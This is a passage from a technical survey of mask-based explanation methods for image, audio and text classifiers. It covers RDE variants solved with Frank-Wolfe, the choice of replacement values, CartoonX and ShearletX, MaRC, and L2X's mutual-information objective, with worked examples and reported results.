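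The linear function predicts a fall of 0.06 for a full step, and the user can also decide from this value when to stop. The predicted fall is zero exactly when no permitted direction lowers the distortion to first order. If the distortion were convex (bowl-shaped), a mask with a predicted fall of zero would be optimal. For a neural network the distortion is usually not convex, so Frank-Wolfe can end at a mask that is far from the best one.

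### From separate budgets to one ordering

RC-RDE gives one mask per budget, so someone who doesn't know the right budget has to look at several. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta show MNIST maps for budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 pixels, and STL-10 maps for budgets from 2000 to 8000. Multi-rate RDE (MR-RDE) averages the masks for different budgets into one map, so a pixel scores higher the more budgets it appears under. This ranks pixels that a single mask would leave tied at 0 or 1. MR-RDE takes as much computation as solving RC-RDE once for every budget.

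The masks for different budgets need not fit together, however. Consider

$$\Phi(x)=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\bigl(x_3\wedge(x_4\vee x_5\vee x_6)\bigr)$$

at the input $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, with coin flips for the hidden features. The output is 1 because of the first two features.

| Fixed features | Probability of keeping the output | $D(S)$, with the factor ½ |
|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0.719 | 0.141 |
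| {3} | 0.906 | 0.047 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0.938 | 0.031 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 |

The best single feature is $x_3$, since a random draw usually sets at least one of the last three features to 1. The best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$. Averaging the 0/1 masks for these two budgets gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ a value of 0.5 each, so they are tied in the map. No ordering of the features can be optimal at both budgets, because the best pair doesn't contain the best single feature.

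Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta address this directly by optimising the whole ordering (Ord-RDE). Let $p_k$ be the list of $k$ ones followed by $d-k$ zeros. A permutation matrix $\Pi$, which has a single 1 in every row and column, assigns each feature a place in the order, so $\Pi p_k$ is the mask that keeps the first $k$ features. Ord-RDE minimises the total distortion over all budgets:

$$\min_\Pi\;\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}D(\Pi p_k).$$

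In the example, the order 3, 1, 2 has a total distortion of 0.078 and the order 1, 2, 3 has 0.141, so Ord-RDE puts $x_3$ first. This order has a better first feature, but its first two features are not the perfect pair $x_1, x_2$. RC-RDE with $k=2$ is the better choice for someone who wants exactly two features.

There are far too many orderings to try, so this problem needs a relaxation as well. In place of permutation matrices, Ord-RDE allows doubly stochastic matrices, whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1 in every row and column. The matrix

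$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

places features 1 and 2 half in first and half in second position. The mask for one feature is then $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and the mask for two is $(1,1,0)$. In every such matrix, each feature's entry can only grow with the budget, so the masks for different budgets always fit together.

The set of doubly stochastic matrices is called the Birkhoff polytope, and its corners are the permutation matrices. Frank-Wolfe suits this set well because minimising a linear function over it is the assignment problem, matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, which standard algorithms solve in a number of operations that grows with $d^3$. Projecting a matrix back onto the set is harder, so Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta compare Frank-Wolfe with projected gradient descent for RC-RDE and MR-RDE but not for Ord-RDE. They solve Ord-RDE with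 a stochastic Frank-Wolfe method, which estimates each gradient from a random sample.

The cubic growth in work per step limits Ord-RDE to small inputs. For MNIST, the matrix has about 615,000 entries and $d^3$ is about $4.8\times10^8$. For a 96 by 96 colour image with three values per pixel, the matrix would have 764 million entries and $d^3$ would be about $2\times10^{13}$. The reported STL-10 results include MR-RDE but not Ord-RDE.

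Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta report that both MR-RDE and Ord-RDE outperform the 2019 version of RDE and the other methods in the relevance-ordering test, in a comparison that includes the same seven baselines as before. Part of this gain follows from the design, because Ord-RDE minimises the sum of the distortions along the curve used in the test. The result is still informative about the solvers, because the problem is not convex and an algorithm could easily have ended at a poor ordering. The 2019 masks also had no order among their zeros.

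These comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and test convolutional networks that were already standard then, on digits and small photographs. The 2026 papers by Refaeli and colleagues, by Karakaya and Ercetin, and by Sarpong and Commey are only indirectly relevant, since none of them tests optimised relaxed masks on a current large model. The published rankings are therefore evidence about small image classifiers and may not hold for larger ones.

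## What replaces the hidden features, and what the mask acts on

A relevance map also depends on the values that take the place of the hidden features. The 2019 experiments drew these values from a Gaussian fitted to the training images, while the Boolean examples used fair coin flips. Take $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ once more, but let the replacement for $x_3$ be 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. With nothing fixed, the output is now 1 with probability

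$$1-0.9\cdot 0.75=0.325,$$

down from 0.625. Fixing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone raises the probability to 0.55, and fixing both raises it to 1. At δ = 0.6, the smallest relevant set therefore grows from the empty set to {1,2}, although the classifier and the input are the same as before. The biased coin sets $x_3$ to 0, which makes the output 1, only one time in ten instead of half of the time.

A constant replacement value works even worse here. Replacing every feature with 0 makes $\neg x_3$ true, and replacing every feature with 1 reproduces the input. The output stays at 1 in both cases, so the empty set counts as a perfect explanation.

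### Constants, blur, noise and infilling

For photographs, researchers mostly choose among five kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Value of a hidden pixel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | one fixed colour | changes nothing where the image already has that colour |
| Blur | the same pixel in a blurred copy of the image | leaves colours and coarse shapes visible |
| Independent noise | a separate random value | makes the hidden area look like static |
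| Fitted Gaussian | a random value with the mean and covariance of the training images | takes no account of the kept pixels |
| Generative infilling | a network's guess based on the kept pixels | can restore the evidence that the mask hid |

In their general account of RDE, Kolek and colleagues class only infilling as in-distribution, meaning that the completed input resembles the classifier's training data. A Gaussian with the right covariance can give the hidden areas realistic smoothness, but its samples do not depend on the kept pixels, so the two parts of the image do not fit together.

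Chang and colleagues introduced infilling for image classifiers in 2018, and Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, combined it with RDE. They train a generator $G$ to complete partly hidden inputs, together with a second network, the critic, that tries to tell completed inputs from real ones. The generator improves by fooling the critic. The input to the classifier is then

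$$y=s\odot x+(1-s)\odot G(x,s,n),$$

where $n$ is random noise that lets the generator produce different completions. If the training succeeds, $y$ is approximately a random draw from the data, given the kept features. The reference distribution then changes with the mask.

Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the photograph with a second plausible photograph, and if every entry is 0.5, the result looks like neither. Heiß and colleagues therefore also use random 0/1 masks, in which feature $i$ is kept with probability $\theta_i$, and optimise these probabilities. Gradients can't be passed through a random 0/1 choice, so they approximate each choice with a smooth function that nearly always returns a value close to 0 or 1.

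### Whether replacements should look realistic

Suppose a classifier was trained on clean photographs, and its score collapses whenever half of an image is static, whatever the other half shows. Every mask that fills half of the image with static then has a high distortion, and the map reflects the classifier's reaction to static. Heiß and colleagues object to replacing hidden features with noise or constant colours for this reason. The classifier may not have learned a sensible decision boundary far from its training data, so we can't tell whether the score changed because the hidden features mattered or because the input was strange.

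Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reject infilling because of the opposite danger. If a mask leaves a feature out, either the classifier didn't need it or the generator put it back, and the mask alone doesn't show which. For example, if a generator always paints a car near a traffic light, a mask that keeps only the traffic light would preserve the score for "car", even if the classifier doesn't use traffic lights. Macdonald and colleagues also keep to Gaussians in their Frank-Wolfe paper, arguing that replacements that fit the data more closely can make it harder to uncover a classifier's reasoning. They cite Janzing and colleagues (2020) and Macdonald and colleagues (2020).

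Two yes/no features are enough to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the features always agree in the data, so only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ ever occur. Three classifiers give the same output on both of these inputs. At $(1,1)$ and δ = 0.9, their smallest relevant sets are:

| Classifier | Independent coin flips | Infilling from the data |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1\wedge x_2$ | {1,2} | {1} or {2} |
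| $x_1\vee x_2$ | {1} or {2} | {1} or {2} |
| $x_1$ | {1} | {1} or {2} |

Infilling gives the same answer for all three classifiers, and {2} counts as an explanation even for the one that ignores $x_2$. With coin flips, the classifiers get different answers because they are also tested on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A supporter of infilling can reply that the training data never determined the outputs on those two inputs, so the differences may be accidents of training. A critic can answer that these accidents are still part of the classifier and will matter as soon as someone uses it on data where the two features disagree.

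Independent replacement is better for finding out which features the function responds to, such as whether a bank's model uses an applicant's postcode. If the model uses only income, but income and postcode are strongly correlated, infilling could make the postcode look sufficient.

Infilling is better for finding out which features let a person who knows the data predict the model's decision. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob has now seen many photographs and can sensibly fill in the pixels Alice doesn't send. Alice can often send fewer pixels, but the ones Bob fills in then help preserve the score.

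Most relevance maps are meant to show what one model uses on one input, which favours independent replacement. But that argument is weak if the classifier mainly reacts to how unusual the completed inputs are. It is useful to compute a map with each kind of replacement, because a large difference between the maps suggests that features are correlated or that the classifier behaves oddly on inputs unlike the data.

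### Infilling for sound

Heiß and colleagues tested infilling on a classifier that names the instrument in a short recording from NSynth, a library of single notes. They describe each note by the magnitude (strength) and phase (position in the cycle) of each frequency from 20 to 8000 Hz. The mask can hide either the magnitude or the phase. The generator has about 737,000 parameters. Its training did not fully converge, but they found the completions satisfactory.

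For one guitar note, the mask showed that the classifier relied strongly on frequencies between 30 and 60 Hz, where only the guitar recordings have a characteristic slope. For a bass note, the mask gave more weight to the range from 100 to 230 Hz. Many of the frequencies the mask kept had almost no magnitude, so the absence of a frequency can also be evidence for an instrument.

They then reduced the mask to two features, the whole magnitude spectrum and the whole phase spectrum, and optimised one mask for all notes of an instrument. The values are the probabilities $\theta$ of keeping each spectrum:

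| Instruments | Magnitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar, flute, reed, keyboard | 0 to 0.14 | about 1 |
| Organ | 0.83 | 1 |
| Bass, vocal, brass | about 1 | about 1 |
| String | 1 | 0 |
| Mallet | 0.005 | 0.22 |

For most instruments, the classifier relies largely on phase. The values for the mallet are low because the score changed so little, even when the generator replaced everything, that the penalty for keeping features outweighed the distortion. They do not mean that the classifier ignores the recording. Heiß and colleagues conclude that, with raw scores, the penalty generally needs adjusting from case to case.

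The guitar results are hard to reconcile. The single note seemed to depend on its low-frequency magnitudes, yet magnitude as a whole gets a value of 0 for guitars. The note may have been unusual, and the two experiments used different penalties. Infilling could also explain the discrepancy. If the phases are enough to identify the instrument as a guitar, the generator can restore the typical guitar slope, and the magnitudes then look unnecessary even if the classifier relies on them.

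### Two infilling choices for radio maps

A second experiment concerns a model that estimates radio signal strength at each place in a city. The data, RadioMapSeer, contain 700 city maps with 80 transmitters each. The model receives the transmitter's location, a city map with some buildings missing, and a few signal measurements. In one example, it correctly drew a radio shadow behind a building that was missing from its map. Heiß and colleagues wanted to know whether it had inferred the building from the measurements or from the pattern of other buildings.

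Here the features are whole buildings and single measurements. There are few enough of them for a greedy search, which starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the feature that lowers the distortion most. The distortion counts only changes in a small patch around the missing building.

Hidden buildings were deleted from the map. Two strategies were compared for hidden measurements, either deleting them too or filling them in with estimates from a second model that receives only the transmitter and the kept buildings. With few buildings on the map, little blocks the signal, so these estimates are too bright and the search favours features that darken the map. If hidden measurements are deleted instead, adding measurements usually brightens the map, so the search favours features that brighten it.

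When Heiß and colleagues filled in all the hidden measurements, the most influential features were those in the shadow of the missing building. Without the building, these places would have had a clear line to the transmitter, so their weak signal revealed the building. When only 2.5% of the hidden measurements were filled in and the rest deleted, bright measurements just in front of the building also became influential, because they kept the model from drawing the building too large. Both explanations are sensible, and they differ because each replacement strategy starts the search from a different wrong map.

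Kolek and colleagues later used the same idea during training. They added a penalty for any change in the model's estimate at the missing building's location when all the other buildings are removed from the input. This pushes the model to rely on measurements there instead of patterns in the city map.

### Masks on something other than pixels

A person can interpret the frequencies and buildings in these experiments, but can rarely interpret a single pixel. Pixel masks on photographs also tend to be scattered dots, because the penalty $\lambda\|s\|_1$ is the same for fifty pixels spread over an image as for fifty that form an ear. If a few dots on an object are enough to raise the score, keeping the area between them increases the penalty and improves the score little.

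The general form of RDE lets the mask act on any description of the input. Write $x=f(h)$, where $h$ is a list of coefficients and $f$ turns them back into an image or a sound. The mask then blends coefficients:

$$y=f\bigl(s\odot h+(1-s)\odot v\bigr),$$

with $v$ drawn from a reference distribution over coefficients. The rest of the method stays the same.

A good description of the input can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a classifier receives a point in the plane and uses only its direction from the origin. Neither the horizontal nor the vertical coordinate alone determines the direction, so a mask on these coordinates has to keep both. If we describe the point by its angle and distance instead, the mask can keep the angle and hide the distance.

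For images, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues chose wavelets, which are also used in image compression. A wavelet transform represents an image as coarse averages and differences at finer and finer scales. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, turns a row of four brightness values (8, 8, 2, 2) into an average of 5, a difference of 3 between each half and that average, and two differences of 0 within the halves, so two nonzero coefficients describe four pixels. A uniform row of any length needs only one nonzero coefficient. Natural images consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges, so most of their wavelet coefficients are close to zero.

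### CartoonX

Kolek and colleagues call their method CartoonX because mathematicians call images made of smooth areas with sharp boundaries "cartoon-like". CartoonX solves the same relaxed problem as RDE on pixels, minimising $D(s)+\lambda\|s\|_1$, but its mask acts on the wavelet coefficients $h$. The noise $v$ is Gaussian, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each scale, because coarse and fine coefficients differ greatly in size. Every mask entry starts at 1, and the optimiser takes 2,000 gradient steps, estimating the distortion from 64 noise samples at each step.

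To display the result, CartoonX multiplies the mask by the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image and transforms the product back into pixels. This produces a simplified version of the photograph, in which brightness does not measure relevance. A black area may have been irrelevant, or relevant and already black. Large blurry areas can be represented with few coefficients, so their presence is weak evidence of relevance. Fine detail takes many, so CartoonX should keep it only where the classifier needs it. In a photograph of a basketball player, for example, the player and the basket remained, while the crowd became a blur.

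Kolek and colleagues find the method most useful for explaining wrong decisions. One classifier labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture he seems to be holding a baby. Another image, of a dog on a leopard-patterned chair, was labelled "Egyptian cat", and the CartoonX picture combined the dog's head and parts of the chair into the shape of a cat. These explanations are plausible, but they are human interpretations of blurry pictures. Testing them would require new images, such as one of the same man in the same pose without the dog. The paper also shows cases where the CartoonX picture makes no sense to a person.

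The numerical tests used images of 256 by 256 pixels and two classifiers trained on ImageNet. Kolek and colleagues ran a version of the relevance-ordering test on 100 random images, with wavelet coefficients in place of pixels for CartoonX. Distortion fell faster for CartoonX than for RDE on pixels and several established methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation. CartoonX also had lower distortion and a sparser mask than RDE on pixels for every penalty they tried.

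But wavelets already compress photographs well, so a small number of coefficients can preserve both most of the image and the classifier's score without much selection for relevance. Kolek and colleagues had expected an efficiency gain for this reason. They also point out that randomly ordered wavelet coefficients do no better than randomly ordered pixels, which rules out the simplest objection, that any selection of wavelet coefficients would outperform pixels. A stronger baseline would keep the *largest* wavelet coefficients, as a compression program does, without using the classifier. Only an advantage over that baseline would show how much CartoonX gains by using the classifier.

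Replacing hidden coefficients with noise gave much more meaningful pictures than setting them to zero, in the example shown. The choice of distortion measure mattered little. The Haar wavelet produced pictures made of large square blocks, so the paper recommends smoother wavelets. With 16 noise samples, one explanation took 45 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 34 seconds for RDE on pixels and half a second for integrated gradients, which only averages gradients along a path.

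### ShearletX and artificial edges

Wavelets handle long edges poorly because they cover roughly square areas. At a resolution of 1/64 of the image's width, it takes about 64 wavelets in a row to follow an edge across the image. Shearlets are elongated and come in many orientations. At the same resolution, a shearlet's length is about the square root of 1/64, or 1/8 of the image's width, so eight of them can cover the edge.

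Kutyniok gives the general result that, for cartoon-like images whose boundaries are smooth curves, the error after keeping the best $N$ shearlet coefficients falls at least as fast as $N^{-1}(\log N)^{3/2}$, up to a constant factor. No comparable system can beat this rate by more than the logarithmic factor. For wavelets, the error falls only like $N^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many coefficients.

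Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, use shearlets in a method called ShearletX. Let $h$ be the shearlet coefficients of the image and $f$ the inverse transform. ShearletX maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(f(s\odot h+(1-s)\odot v))\bigr]-\lambda_1\|s\|_1-\lambda_2\|f(s\odot h)\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards a high class probability, as in Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game. The last term is new and sums the absolute pixel values of the explanation. A large blurry area may need only a few coefficients, but every pixel it lights up now adds to the penalty. In the examples, the explanations keep a frog's green and a foxhound's brown head, where colour matters to the classifier, and drop or distort colours elsewhere. However, the penalty favours dark areas over bright ones, since a black area adds nothing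 to it whether or not it is relevant.

The same extra penalty improves CartoonX. Kolek and colleagues call the resulting wavelet method WaveletX, and find that the penalty removes the ambiguous blurry areas. ShearletX produces crisper edges than WaveletX.

Kolek and colleagues designed ShearletX to avoid a dilemma with pixel masks. An unrestricted pixel mask can cut shapes into an image. For example, if the mask keeps an ear-shaped piece of a plain wall, the classifier receives the outline of an ear that wasn't in the photograph. Smooth masks, such as those of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, mostly prevent this but can't separate a fine pattern from irrelevant detail right beside it. ShearletX needs no smoothness rule, and Kolek and colleagues prove that its masks cannot create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution.

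The proof relies on how shearlet coefficients behave at finer and finer scales $a$. Where the image has no edge in a given direction, the coefficients for that place and direction shrink faster than any power of $a$. For every $k$, there is a constant $C_k$ such that

$$|h(a)|\le C_k\,a^k .$$

If no mask entry exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the masked coefficients are at most $M C_k a^k$, so they shrink just as fast. A new edge would require coefficients that shrink more slowly.

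The theorem's argument doesn't apply exactly to a digital photograph, which has only finitely many scales. For example, setting the two finest Haar wavelet differences of the row (1, 2, 3, 4) to zero gives (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), which turns an even slope into a step twice as high as any in the original. Smoother wavelets and shearlets reduce this effect. The theorem also covers only the explanation picture, in which hidden coefficients are zero. During optimisation, the classifier receives noise in their place, and that noise can contain its own edges.

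Kolek and colleagues therefore also measure artificial edges directly, using a hallucination score that counts the edges in the explanation that are absent from the original image. They report that ShearletX outperforms earlier mask methods on this score. The score detects invented edges, but an explanation could contain only original edges and still show the wrong ones.

### MaRC and connected regions

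Although text has no natural wavelets, the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, point out that a highlighted "good" means little unless the reader can also see whether "not" comes before it. Their method, MaRC, encourages the mask to keep connected stretches of text or regions of an image.

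MaRC gives each feature $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and computes the mask from them:

$$s_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Bigr).$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance between two words or pixels, and the sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A word with weight 4 and width 4 adds 4 to its own sum, 3.1 to each neighbour's sum and 1.5 to the sums of words two places away. With width 0.5, it adds 0.5 to each neighbour's sum and almost nothing beyond that. A sum of 3.1 gives a mask entry of 0.96, and a sum of −3.1 gives 0.04. The objective rewards large widths, so neighbouring words tend to get similar entries. This reward grows only with the logarithm of the width, so the mask can still change sharply where the classifier's score requires it.

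The full objective, to be minimised over the weights and widths, is

$$-L(\tilde x)+L(\tilde x^{c})+\alpha_s\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i s_i\Bigr)^2-\frac{\alpha_\sigma}{n}\sum_i\log\sigma_i .$$

$L$ is the logarithm of the class probability, $\tilde x$ is the input with everything outside the mask replaced, and $\tilde x^{c}$ is its complement, with everything inside the mask replaced. The first two terms combine Fong and Vedaldi's preservation and deletion games. If a film review contains two equally enthusiastic sentences, marking one is enough for preservation alone. The complement would then still contain the other and score highly, so MaRC's objective favours marking both. This addresses a weakness of plain RDE, which can give a feature a 0 because another feature makes it redundant.

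For text, MaRC replaces hidden words with padding tokens, which come close to a neutral constant because language models learn to disregard them during training. Images have no equivalent, so Brinner and Zarrieß average over several replacements, which may include plain colours and a blurred copy. Using a single colour could make part of the mask meaningless. They also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels.

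The text experiment used film reviews in which human annotators had marked the passages that justify a positive or negative verdict. The classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018, trained without the annotations. MaRC scored 0.473 on a measure of word overlap with the human annotations, and the best of the other methods scored 0.436. On a stricter measure that requires whole passages to match, MaRC scored 0.163 against 0.125. Its selections matched the human annotations better than those of the other methods, but still missed most of the marked passages.

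Two further measures use the classifier's class probability. Sufficiency is the average drop in this probability when only the highest-ranked words remain, with the share of words kept ranging from 5% to 95%, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the average drop when those words are removed instead, so higher is better.

| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Passage match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.163 |
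| MaRC without the reward for width | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.091 |
| MaRC without the complement term | 0.052 | 0.304 | 0.123 |
| Occlusion (hiding stretches of text in turn) | 0.022 | 0.415 | 0.125 |
| Sampled Shapley values | −0.015 | 0.728 | 0.079 |

Removing the reward for width cuts the match with human passages by almost half but hardly changes the two measures of the classifier's behaviour. Connectedness therefore makes the explanations look more like human ones without making them describe the classifier much better or worse. The complement term matters more for describing the classifier, because removing it lowers comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304.

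On 500 ImageNet photographs, MaRC had the best sufficiency for both classifiers tested, though by small margins. For ResNet-101, a convolutional network, it scored 0.196, and the older method Grad-CAM scored 0.197. The choice of $L$ visibly changed the masks. With the class probability after softmax, MaRC marked only the head and tail of one animal, the parts that set it apart from other classes. With a score based mostly on the class's own raw output, it marked every part that indicated the class.

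Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had better comprehensiveness on ResNet-101. Both often rank pixels scattered across the image highest, and Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that removing such pixels efficiently lowers the classifier's score. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, a method that favours connected regions will tend to hide this.

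## Relevance as mutual information between shown features and output

MaRC and the rate-distortion methods run a new optimisation for every input. A year before RDE appeared, Chen and colleagues trained a single network, the selector, to choose features for any input in one pass. Their method, L2X ("Learning to Explain"), counts a set of features as relevant if someone who sees only those features learns a lot about the model's output, whereas RDE requires a stable score.

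L2X treats the output as a random label $Y$. If a photograph scores 0.97, then $Y$ is "monkey" with probability 0.97. This is the model's label, so it can be wrong about the photograph. The user chooses a number $k$, and the selector picks a set $S$ of $k$ features for each input $X$. With $X_S$ for the values of these features, the problem is

$$\max_{\text{selector}}\; I(X_S;Y).$$

*Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2016) describes the older version of this problem, in which the same set of features is used for all inputs. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so many methods add one feature at a time.

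### From mutual information to a training objective

The first step is to write the mutual information as a difference of entropies:

$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X_S)=H(Y)+\mathbb E\bigl[\log P(Y\mid X_S)\bigr].$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the selector, so only the last term matters when comparing selectors. This term is the average log-probability that an ideal observer gives to the model's label after seeing only the shown features. For the brown patch, which always leaves the odds at 90 to 10, this average is −0.469 and the information is 0.531 bits.

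We can't compute $P(Y\mid x_S)$ for a real classifier, because it is the average output over all inputs that share the values $x_S$, and a dataset of photographs rarely contains two such inputs. L2X therefore trains a second network to predict the label from the shown features. If its predictions are $Q(Y\mid x_S)$, then

$$\mathbb E[\log P(Y\mid X_S)]=\mathbb E[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)]+\mathbb E\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)].$$

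The divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is a lower bound. Researchers call this bound variational because varying $Q$ can improve it. If the true odds are 90 to 10 but the predictor gives 70 to 30, the average log-probability drops to −0.637, and the estimated information is 0.363 bits instead of 0.531.

In principle, every set $S$ needs its own predictor. With $k=10$ and a text of 400 words, there are about $2.6\times10^{19}$ sets. Chen and colleagues instead use one network $g$ for all of them, and give it the full-length input with every hidden feature set to 0.

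### Drawing a set in a way that allows gradients

Gradient methods can't adjust a choice that is either made or not made, so L2X also needs a smooth version of choosing. Suppose the selector gives three features the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to draw a feature is to add random noise $G_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and pick the largest sum. Each feature then wins with exactly its own probability. L2X replaces "pick the largest" with

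$$C_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl((\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\bigr)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. If the noise values are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.4, feature 2 has the largest sum. At $\tau=1$ the three entries are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. At $\tau=0.1$, the value that Chen and colleagues use, they are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, which is close to a clean choice.

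To choose $k$ features, L2X draws $k$ such vectors independently and takes the largest entry in each position. The result $V$ is a soft mask, and the final objective is

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_y P(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\bigl(y\mid V_\theta\odot X\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Gradient ascent adjusts the selector's weights $\theta$ and the predictor's weights $\alpha$ together. Training needs only inputs and the classifier's outputs on them, so the classifier can be a black box and the inputs need no labels. After training, the user drops the predictor, runs the selector once on a new input and keeps the $k$ features to which the selector assigns the largest weights.

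Independent draws can pick the same feature more than once. If four features are equally likely, four draws pick only 2.7 different ones on average. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) gives the example of a six-word film review, "read the book forget the movie". With $k=10$, L2X could have shown the whole review but showed only part, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Xie and Ermon add the Gumbel noise only once and keep the $k$ largest sums, which gives $k$ different features. They then smooth this operation. On film reviews, their method raised the share of labels preserved by the selected words from 90.7% to 91.7%. For selected sentences, the share rose from 82.9% to 83.2%.

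### The 2018 experiments

Chen and colleagues first used four artificial datasets in which a known rule produces the label, so they knew which features were relevant. They trained a neural network on each dataset as the model to explain. In the first dataset, the label depends on the product of two of the ten features, so neither feature alone gives any information about it. In the second, the label depends on the squares of four features, and in the third, on a sum of four different functions, each of a single feature. In the fourth, the first feature largely determines which of two groups of four other features produces the label, so the relevant features change from input to input.

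They ranked the features by relevance for 10,000 inputs per dataset and recorded the median rank of the relevant ones. L2X did best on the third and fourth datasets. On the first, it shared the lead with SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each input with a reference input. All methods were nearly perfect on the second. L2X was also faster than SHAP and LIME at explaining 10,000 inputs, even counting the time to train the selector, though for only a few inputs the training would take more time than it saved.

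They then used film reviews from IMDB, which average 231 words, and handwritten threes and eights from MNIST. They fed the classifier only the selected features, with zeros elsewhere, and counted how often it gave the same label as for the full input. For the reviews, they also asked people to guess the sentiment from the selected text.

| Classifier | Features shown | Classifier keeps its label | People agree with the label |
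|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, reviews | 10 words | about 91% | 84.4% |
| Recurrent network, reviews | 1 sentence | about 85% | 77.4% |
| Convolutional network, 3 or 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

Readers agreed with the first classifier's label 83.3% of the time when they saw the entire review, about as often as when they saw only the ten selected words. This comparison slightly overstates how well the ten words work, because Chen and colleagues left out reviews whose selected words looked neutral to the readers.

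A small part of the input was often enough to keep the label. The reported accuracies on text and digits are for L2X alone, so they don't show that it finds better words than other methods. With two classes, a constant guess can be right half the time. Setting hidden words to zero is also milder here than it would be for photographs, because the first classifier was trained on many reviews padded to 400 words. All these networks are small models from 2018, and ten words may not be enough to preserve the output of a current language model on a long document.

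### Mutual information as a distortion

Hiding features usually costs information about the output, and we can read this loss as a distortion. For a fixed set $S$,

$$\mathbb E_X\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_S)\bigr)\Bigr]=H(Y\mid X_S)-H(Y\mid X)=I(X;Y)-I(X_S;Y).$$

The first step splits the logarithm of the ratio into two averages, and the second adds and subtracts $H(Y)$. The left-hand side measures how far the prediction from the shown features lies from the full prediction, averaged over inputs. Since $I(X;Y)$ doesn't depend on $S$, the fixed set with the most information about $Y$ also has the least average divergence.

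For the function $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ with all eight inputs equally likely, the full input carries 0.954 bits about the output. $X_3$ alone carries 0.549 bits, so showing only $x_3$ gives an average distortion of 0.406 bits.

The same divergence appears in the information bottleneck, a trade-off between compressing an input and preserving its information about a target. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek derive this distortion from an objective that contains only mutual information terms. *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (2022) accordingly describes the bottleneck as a rate-distortion problem with Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distortion. L2X has the same kind of distortion but, like RDE, measures the rate in features instead of bits.

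The formula requires hiding features by averaging the classifier's output over the values they take in the data when the shown features equal $x_S$, which gives $P(Y\mid x_S)$. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, prove that, for a given distribution of the inputs, no other prediction from $x_S$ obeys the laws of probability. Independent replacement is consistent only with a distribution in which the features are independent. Blurring doesn't qualify because a blurred pixel still depends on the value it is supposed to hide.

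Like infilling, L2X can therefore make a feature that the classifier ignores seem relevant because it is correlated with one that the classifier uses. Covert and colleagues point out this drawback themselves and suggest other ways of removing features for users who care about how the model computes its prediction.

### Only RDE penalises variation between fillings

RDE and L2X also take their averages in a different order. (What follows is a calculation from the two definitions, not a result from either paper.) Suppose both methods draw the completed input $y$ from the same distribution. For one input $x$ with two classes, their distortions are

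$$\text{RDE:}\quad \mathbb E\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr],\qquad\text{L2X:}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\Phi(x)\,\|\,\mathbb E[\Phi(y)]\bigr),$$

where the divergence compares the two label distributions that these scores stand for. RDE measures the error of every filling and then averages. L2X averages the predictions first and measures the error of the result.

In the earlier example of an input that scores 0.5, half the fillings score 0 and half score 1. RDE gives this set a distortion of 0.125, all from the variance term. The average score is still 0.5, so L2X gives the same set a distortion of zero.

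L2X ignores how the classifier's score varies across fillings of the hidden pixels because this variation doesn't affect how well an observer can guess the label. The chance of "monkey" is 50% whether the classifier always gives 0.5 or gives 1 for half of the fillings and 0 for the rest. RDE is the better choice for someone who wants to know whether the hidden pixels affect the score, since in the second case they can move it from 0 to 1.

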